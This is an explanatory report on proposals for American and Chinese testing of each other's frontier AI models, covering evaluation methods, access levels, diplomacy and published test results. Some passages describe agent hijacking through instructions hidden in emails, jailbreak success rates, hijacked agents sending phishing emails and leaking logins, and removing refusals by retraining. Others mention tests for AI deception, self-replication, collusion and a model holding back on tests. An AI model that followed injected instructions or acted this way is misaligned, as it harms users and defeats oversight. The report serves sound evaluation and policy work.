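# Joint and reciprocal safety testing of American and Chinese frontier AI models

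## What joint and reciprocal testing would involve

Joint and reciprocal safety testing would have the United States and China test each other's most capable AI models for danger, test them together, or let a third country test them. Researchers and policy bodies have proposed several versions, and the two governments have held occasional talks on AI since 2024. The tests would check for a few serious harms, mainly help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that a model could act outside human control.

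A dangerous model built in either the United States or China can cause harm in both, for example by helping criminals. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked at why rivals have worked together on strategic technology, and the first reason they give is a risk that no state can manage alone. In one of their cases, from the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides stood to gain from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. It is much less clear whether tests of AI models could be shared without revealing sensitive information.

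Each government also worries about the other using AI as a weapon. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that American officials tightened control over their own companies' models partly because they suspected that entities in China could use the models to attack critical US infrastructure, and that Chinese leaders have similar fears about their own networks. A November 2025 article in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, pointed out a more practical motive for joint work, which is that it could reduce duplication in research both countries already pay for at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in July that the United States may lead in tests and safeguards for now, but that the next advance could just as well come from China, and both countries would benefit from having it.

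### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by Chinese researchers with contributions from Western ones, defines the frontier by capability and deliberately sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it.

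A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 3 trillion of them, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send in requests and get answers back.

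A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can help cause serious harm or act outside human control. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions. Others are "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A third kind gives the model tools and a task with many steps.

A test of that last kind might check whether a model can break into a computer network (the numbers here are invented). The testers build a small practice network, leave a known flaw in one machine, and hide a random string of characters in a protected file. They give the model a command line and tell it to find the string. The model cannot guess the string, so producing it proves that the model broke in. Because a model's behavior varies, the testers run the task 20 times. If the model finds the string in 7 runs, it scores 35%. The testers repeat this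 over several dozen tasks of rising difficulty and compare the result with the scores of human experts, or with a danger threshold that everyone accepted beforehand.

That 35% depends heavily on the testers' elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training they use to bring out the most a model can do. Small changes can matter a lot. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which sharply improved language models' performance on many tasks when researchers first tried it. With better hacking tools, the model in the example might succeed in 14 runs. A low score can therefore mean that the model is harmless or that the testers did too little to elicit its abilities, and an outsider who sees only the number can't tell which. A good elicitation method is also valuable in itself, since it makes a model more capable for whoever uses it.

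Red teaming is less structured. Testers try to make a model misbehave or get past its safeguards by any route they can think of. In a May paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it one of the most important ways companies find and patch problems before a wide release. Red teaming more often measures how hard an attacker would have to work to get a model's help, while an evaluation of the first sort measures what the model could do for the attacker.

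### Three arrangements

In a joint exercise, American and Chinese testers work on the same models under one plan. They choose the tasks and settings together and have to reconcile their interpretations of the results. In 2024 the AI safety institutes of two allies, the United States and Britain, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Bucknall and colleagues use this work as their example of true collaboration, in contrast to states endorsing a common aim and then pursuing it separately.

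Reciprocal access requires less contact than joint testing. Each side gives the other's testers access to its own models on matching terms, and the two teams need not plan tests together or meet. American testers would run their preferred tests on a Chinese model, Chinese testers would run theirs on an American one, and each team would write its own report, so neither would have to trust the other's methods. Matching terms are hard to arrange, however, because the two countries' companies do not release their models in the same way.

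A neutral host, meaning a third country or body, could test both sides' models itself or provide a place for the two sides to test them. A host that only provides a secure building and computers mainly has to keep both sides' secrets, while one that does the testing needs its own experts and the trust of both governments in its findings. MacCarthy proposes a related system in which a neutral technical body would write standards for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors, who could work anywhere, would test every model against those standards, including open Chinese models, and certify the ones that passed. The United States could then require cloud providers and model-sharing sites to check that a foreign open model had passed before hosting it.

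### What each arrangement has to settle

The parties to any testing arrangement must first decide which models it covers. If "frontier" has no fixed threshold, they need either a list of named models or a rule for adding new ones. They also need to say whether it covers models that a company uses internally and never sells. Open-weight models are a difficult case because the developer has already given everyone access. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open-source models, and China's access to American ones, among the issues that the two governments must address to set their talks on the right path.

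Pre-release access to a model does more for safety than access after launch, because the developer can still fix what testers find before the public uses it. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* describes the US process, in which the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reviews companies' models before launch. CAISI's earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic found vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. Timing matters even more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. But an unreleased model is also a trade secret, and a company that accepts CAISI's staff in the weeks before a launch may object to a team from Beijing.

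MacCarthy's three areas (cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of control) are the usual candidates for joint testing. Bucknall and colleagues note that a serious test of offensive cyber skills can require testers to share sensitive information, whereas a test for false or biased content does not. The two sides could learn to work together by starting with less sensitive subjects, but they would learn little about the dangers that made them want to cooperate. Partly because of this problem, Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluation as a harder area for rivals to cooperate on than agreeing on protocols or researching ways to verify claims about AI systems, though they do not advise against it.

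Then there is the access level, which is how much the testers get. There are roughly four:

1. Ordinary queries. Testers send requests and read the answers, as a customer would, with every safeguard in place. They learn what a member of the public could get out of the model, including by trickery.
2. Queries without safeguards. The developer turns off its filters and supplies a version that does not refuse. Testers now see what the model is able to do, where before they saw only what it would agree to do.
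3. Sight of the model's internals. Testers can inspect the calculations inside the model while it works. This may help them distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is holding back.
4. The weights themselves. Testers run their own copy and can retrain it, which is the closest they can get to what a thief or a hostile state could do with it.

Each higher level of access produces stronger findings but greater exposure, and the available technical safeguards differ by level. The first level is too limited for much of what governments want to know. If a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, the tester learns something about the refusal but almost nothing about the underlying knowledge. According to Carvao, CAISI's domestic reviews include access to proprietary models and tests of how someone could bypass their safety systems. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a joint exercise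 can also require privileged access to the testers' own systems, so the testers have something to protect too.

Last, someone has to decide who sees the results. The developer wants a private report and time to fix problems. The governments want to know how worried they should be. Outside experts want enough detail to check the work, and the World Internet Conference report calls for evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". But the full record of a successful attack also shows how to repeat it. A plausible compromise is to exchange scores and a description of the method while each side keeps the transcripts. However, someone who sees only a score indicating little danger and a description of the method could not tell whether the model was harmless or the testers had made too little effort.

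### Open and closed models

The leading American developers keep their model weights private, while several of the leading Chinese ones publish theirs. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) drew this contrast when Moonshot announced that it would publish the weights of Kimi K3 in July. Three months later Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which according to Franzen scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles. In early November Moonshot published that model's weights too (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), so the Chinese models with public weights include highly capable ones.

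An American tester with enough computing power can therefore download a top Chinese model and have the fourth level of access without a treaty or anyone's permission. A Chinese tester has no comparable access to American models, and American AI companies officially bar users in China. According to MacCarthy, Chinese researchers and company experts commonly reach American models through overseas proxies, which the Chinese authorities have tacitly tolerated, though they recently told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models. A proxy allows ordinary queries at best, and the tester may not be certain which model is answering.

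The contrast is less clear than it was, because some Chinese developers keep their strongest models closed. Alibaba's top Qwen models had closed weights from late 2025 through Qwen3.7-Max, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes. In August 2026 Alibaba announced open weights for Qwen3.8-Max, which eWeek's *Alibaba Launches 2.4 Trillion-Parameter Qwen3.8-Max for Autonomous AI Tasks* describes as a first for the Max series. But in November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also appears to keep its models closed, although the evidence is thin. An August 2026 item in DoNews' *字节Seed*, a Chinese news feed about the company's AI team, says ByteDance is sticking to proprietary models built entirely in-house.

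In August, Webster (2026) named in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as developers of open-weight models. The same month, Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that the Shanghai company MiniMax planned to open-source its new model.

Beijing could change this by decree. In July 2026 Chinese authorities talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). MacCarthy, writing that month, thought China was already moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November suggests that no such general rule was in force by then. It seems safer to conclude, as Webster does, that the leadership wants both openness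 and control and has not decided how to balance them.

How well a laboratory can check a rival's safety claim depends on its access to the model. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). With those weights, an American laboratory can check whether that worked by running the model on hacking tasks, then retraining it on hacking material to see how quickly the skill comes back. Alibaba says it removed data aimed at boosting attack skills for Qwen4-Max, but outsiders can only query that model through Alibaba's paid service and draw limited conclusions from its answers. A Chinese laboratory that wants to check a claim by OpenAI or Anthropic is officially not allowed even to query the company's models.

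A simple swap would therefore be lopsided. If each side let the other query its released models, China would gain official access that it now lacks, while the United States would gain little, since it can already download many of the Chinese models and pay to query Qwen4-Max. China could instead offer what American testers cannot get on their own, which is access to models before their weights are released and more than ordinary queries on the closed ones. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably answer that Chinese companies have been providing the fourth level of access without getting anything in return since DeepSeek's release in January 2025, so the United States should move first.

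## What the two governments have agreed and who could do the testing

The United States and China have agreed to hold government talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. There is no sign that they have agreed to test each other's models. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to swap advice on testing models before release, which is the closest either government has come in public to such an agreement.

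### What each government has announced

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies involved.

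Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of a dialogue on AI between their governments in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI, though it includes details about 200 Boeing aircraft and more than 400 beef plants. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published soon after the summit by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted this difference and added that Beijing had given no time frame for the dialogue.

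Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, Brookings reported. He also ranked the planned talks among the summit's three most important achievements, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The White House text contains no signed protocol, however, and the Chinese spokesperson spoke only of agreeing to hold talks.

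The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (fact sheet quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. Chinese state media continued to write "AI", for instance in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) three days later.

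The September summit also produced a channel for reporting AI incidents, and this time both governments said so, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) could not tell which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, the public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

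Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, in prepared remarks, that the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release. He was looking ahead to the next Trump-Xi meeting, in Shenzhen. The text is in Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His statement gives only one government's expectation of a future conversation about methods, and the two countries could exchange best practices without either showing the other a model or a test result.

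Neither of two accounts of the leaders' meeting on 19 November confirms that anyone exchanged testing practices in Shenzhen, or that the dialogue due by November met there. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and should make sure that AI stays under human control. It also reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it does not mention testing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on a television interview that Bessent gave the day after the meeting, does not mention testing either. Bessent described a different result, that humans should always be involved in military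 decisions that AI makes.

Even the military understanding is uncertain. In the Chinese account, Xi calls for human control of AI in general, with no mention of military decisions, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further than the officials did, reporting agreement on guardrails that the Chinese account does not include. Such an agreement also seems at odds with Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, reported in Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

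Both governments have confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel, but Bessent is the only source for the exchange of testing practices. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who could test for the United States

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is the obvious candidate to do the testing. Asia Society considers it to have the most expertise in evaluating frontier models within the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all voluntarily agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models. CAISI can recommend changes, but it does not license models and cannot stop a release.

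CAISI has also had a politically difficult year. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had previously worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports while the administration implemented a new executive order. If CAISI needs permission to publish its findings in the United States, it would presumably need much more to share them with Beijing.

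That executive order, which Trump signed on 2 June, set up the main American process for testing models before release. National security agencies, in coordination with CAISI, develop a benchmark for advanced cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They use it to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order encourages the developers of those models to give the government up to 30 days of access before launch. Participation is voluntary, and biological misuse and loss of control are largely outside the order's focus.

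The benchmark is secret, because a published threshold could reveal what the United States knows about cyber attack and defence. This limits what Bessent could offer. American officials might explain to their Chinese counterparts how they bring out a model's full abilities, or how many times they repeat a task, but they are unlikely to share the benchmark or the score at which they start to worry.

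Several security agencies want a part in this work. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, helped draft the order and has bid to lead on frontier models, although it usually coordinates network defence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both attacks and defends computer networks, has much more influence in Washington. Asia Society expects the NSA to insist on a major role in assessing models and deciding when companies release them, but doubts that it belongs in early meetings with China because it is a core intelligence agency.

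The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, gets less attention and may be more useful. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to see whether they could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. According to Asia Society, no other part of the government had run ongoing classified tests of frontier models. The analysis suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange with China, since neither government wants third parties to get help making such weapons. Cyber risks are a more sensitive subject because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure.

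There is a small precedent for producing something shareable from secret tests. The NNSA and Anthropic developed classifiers, filters that try to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, and other developers are getting the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Those developers are mostly American companies, though, and sharing with a Chinese laboratory would be much harder.

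### Who could test for China

China, unlike the United States, requires legal clearance for generative AI services, mainly through a filing and registration system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC requires developers of large language models to carry out security assessments, and it works with technical bodies such as CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, which suggests that controlling content is one of the system's priorities. A model can pass a content check without anyone having measured its hacking ability.

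Other Chinese ministries could also claim responsibility for testing. The industry ministry deals with technical standards, the public security ministry enforces network security, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, has a growing role in AI policy. None of them is specifically assigned to judge frontier risks.

China has an official description of those risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and CNCERT/CC issued in 2024 and updated in September 2025. The second version covers cyber misuse, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control, and grades risks by level. Asia Society calls it a natural reference document for technical talks. The American order focuses on cyber risks, so on paper the Chinese document covers more of the dangers that joint testing would address.

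Most of the practical testing skill is in research institutions. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has experience with testing and standards. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is also building its ability to evaluate models, but it has been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since 2025, which would make its participation awkward.

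The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy. Its organisers unveiled it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Several members test models, but the network itself does not. An American official seeking a Chinese equivalent of CAISI would therefore have to pick a member or wait for Beijing to pick one. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push China to concentrate testing in a few members with more power.

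Those members also seem less well connected than CAISI. The network has good relations with the leading Chinese AI companies, but its testers do not appear to work as closely inside them as CAISI's testers do inside American companies. They also do not appear to have the links with cyber, biosecurity and police bodies needed to test models under classified conditions. If so, they could discuss published methods with CAISI today, but would struggle to match an American team on the most sensitive tests.

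### The gap between expertise and authority

Asia Society bases its whole argument on what it calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, most of the people who know how to test a frontier model cannot decide what happens to it, and most of the officials who can decide lack that expertise. Any lasting arrangement needs someone to set a danger threshold, someone to run the tests and someone to act on a bad result, but neither government has settled who does what. Asia Society argues that when the leaders endorse talks without settling this, they get a channel for talking but no process that could last.

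Its main evidence is the Geneva talks, where the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and the foreign ministry's North America department led for China. None of these bodies could evaluate a model, and the channel no longer existed after the U.S. administration changed.

The new talks have some of the same weakness. They are part of the trade consultations, so economic officials run them. Bessent is close to the president, but the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and his staff is small. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees China's trade negotiations with the United States, has the rank of a Politburo member, but the commerce ministry beneath him cannot give orders to the security services or the military. The exchange on testing that Bessent promised would need people from CAISI and the Chinese laboratories to take part, and the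 public accounts of the September session do not mention any attending.

I'm not sure the Geneva case can bear all that weight.

The new administration might have dropped the channel no matter who had staffed it, and Asia Society itself accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental. Testing also does not always require regulatory authority. The American and British institutes, neither of which was a regulator, were able to test OpenAI's o1 together in 2024 because the company consented and the two governments trusted each other.

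How much the gap matters probably depends on the arrangement. CAISI and two or three Chinese laboratories could exchange methods with little more than official permission. Reciprocal access is harder because someone has to commit the companies to providing it. Beijing already decides which AI services may launch, so it could probably pressure a reluctant developer. Washington's testing arrangements depend on the companies' consent, and CAISI could not order OpenAI or Anthropic to admit a Chinese team. The US government does have some power to restrict foreign access to models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control rules to temporarily bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, but that power would not help get foreign testers admitted.

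The two sides are also suspicious of each other's requests. Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, which can sound in Washington like a bid for American technology. In Beijing, the US government's close work with American AI companies can look like proof that the companies are part of the national security state. CAISI, the best American tester, is good at testing because it is close to the developers, but that closeness also gives China reason to distrust it. Personal contact might help, but there had been very little by mid-2026. According to Asia Society, US officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community even at international meetings that both attended.

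## Tests already run on the other country's models

American and Chinese institutions already test each other's models, but separately. In April, *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) argued that the two countries should coordinate their testing, and the only joint tests it cited were British and American. In May, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) described unofficial contacts between the two countries. The Brookings Institution and a security centre at Tsinghua University have brought experts together since 2019 to discuss AI in national security. Those meetings helped prepare the Geneva talks of 2024 and led to a Brookings report this year on the risks from non-state actors.

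Neither article mentions American and Chinese testers examining the same model by agreement. Such a test could have happened without being reported, since experts in a private dialogue could run a small exercise without disclosing it. But both articles argue for technical cooperation, and an earlier joint test would have been their best example.

### American tests of Chinese models

By the summer of 2026, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official. The first, on DeepSeek, came out in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private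 ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

The most alarming results were about security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent follow them instead of its user's. In CAISI's simulated tests, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, or wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With one common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

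CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines rather than using the company's paid service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. That is the fourth level of access, so the results describe the model without any filters DeepSeek may add to its own service. A customer using DeepSeek's app might have seen more refusals.

The report also had a political purpose. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI scored the models on cost and on how often they repeated Communist Party narratives, neither of which is a dangerous capability. A Chinese reader could reasonably suspect that the report was trade promotion. The jailbreak figure is still hard to dismiss because the weights are public, so DeepSeek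 or anyone else can try common jailbreaks on the same model.

CAISI's next two reports published no results on jailbreaks or hijacking, which joint testing would aim to cover. For Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, CAISI published results on capability and censorship. The model solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) measured only capability and cost, and concluded in May that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

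CAISI converts test scores into a lag in months using item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points of ability roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

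DeepSeek's own figures put the gap at about two months. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI based its lower estimate partly on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose questions are not public. A similar disagreement arose over GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the model a score of 42% on a private software test, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6. A private test guards against models that saw the questions in training, but the developer cannot check the result. CAISI's reports present the developers' side only through scores they had already published.

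GLM-5.2 did much better on security than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI tested each model with whichever of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked best on it, and never hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building working exploits and contained no malicious wording, so its safeguards apparently respond more to the wording of a request than to the work involved.

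GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI scored only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, so a confident wrong answer would also count against it. The test therefore can't show whether GLM-5.2 has the correct answers someone would need to make a weapon.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but it did not test a version with the refusals removed. It accepts that its safeguard results are therefore a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, since they measure only misuse through prompting. The tests covered roughly what a determined customer could do, even though CAISI had the same access as a hostile state would.

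### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Two Western governments therefore had results on a leading Chinese model while Moonshot could still, in principle, have withheld the weights. According to Just Security, Kimi K3 was also the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from the British institute.

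In ExploitBench, one of the two tests the institutes used, a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

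The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of 10, while the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-defended company.

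Kimi K3's weights were not yet public, so the institutes must have used a hosted copy. They ran only a few of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. A model's host can usually see the test questions, which may be why the institutes held most of them back. Their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. They tested the American models with some safeguards off, but tested Kimi K3 with its normal ones. That probably made little difference here, because those safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting the attacks.

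CAISI can publish within days, as it did for Kimi K3, but it hasn't always. According to the first-hand account in the Just Security article, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out a month after officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication, so the pause either ended quickly or didn't apply to Chinese models.

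MacCarthy and Schonander cite a risk evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help making bioweapons. Just Security reports that Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects that the Communist Party considers sensitive. An ordinary coding test would probably miss this, because its tasks don't mention such subjects. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found more generally in November that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

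### Chinese tests of American models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the broadest Chinese tests of American models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 models in July 2025, nine of them American, eight Chinese and one French. The tests covered seven risk areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. For every area except collusion, the researchers sorted models into green (safe for routine use), yellow (needs stronger safeguards) and red (stop development or deployment) zones.

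No model reached the red zone. All the models were green for hacking and uncontrolled AI research. Most were yellow for persuasion, and a few reasoning models were yellow for deception or self-replication. The laboratory said it could not rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical risks. Knight and Singer later wrote that the laboratory had "identified biological and chemical risks in most models", which is a stronger claim than the laboratory's own. They also pointed out that the laboratory's observations resemble those of leading American developers.

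The Shanghai researchers had uneven access to the nine American models. Four were versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights are public. The other five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the researchers presumably sent ordinary queries and received only the answers that the companies' safeguards allowed. For those five, a low score on the weapons tests could reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. CAISI doesn't have this problem with American models because the companies let it turn off some of the safeguards.

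In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the work with 13 newer models. Five were American, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. In one set of hacking challenges, models quickly solved the easy and medium ones but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a first mistake. Five months later Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network attack, so models seem to have quickly overcome their difficulty with long planning.

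The American and Chinese laboratories have also tested one of the same models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, on some of the same questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 69.7% in Shanghai AI Lab's test and 81.3% in CAISI's. On MMLU-Pro, a broader knowledge test, it scored 83.6% and 89.0% respectively. Different settings may explain the gaps, because the Shanghai researchers used their software's defaults for every model, whereas CAISI's later reports describe using the developer's recommended settings. Two competent laboratories that differ by 12 points on a multiple-choice test could differ by much more on hacking, where results depend more on elicitation. Both laboratories use Inspect, free software from the British institute for running such tests.

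Chinese testers don't always favour Chinese models. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk, with and without five types of jailbreak. They ranked Anthropic's Claude models the safest. They also reported that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version built for long reasoning, was more vulnerable than the ordinary V3.2.

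Tong and colleagues' results for the other companies are harder to reconcile with CAISI's. They placed DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT models alongside or just behind Claude, whereas CAISI had found DeepSeek far easier to jailbreak than American models. The results may differ partly because the Beijing team tested a newer DeepSeek model. Its ranking also covers privacy, hate speech and other everyday harms, on which nearly every model does well. The two teams could resolve much of the disagreement by trying each other's jailbreaks on the same version of DeepSeek, and neither would need any new access. Tong and colleagues have put their benchmark online, but CAISI keeps its main safeguard tests private.

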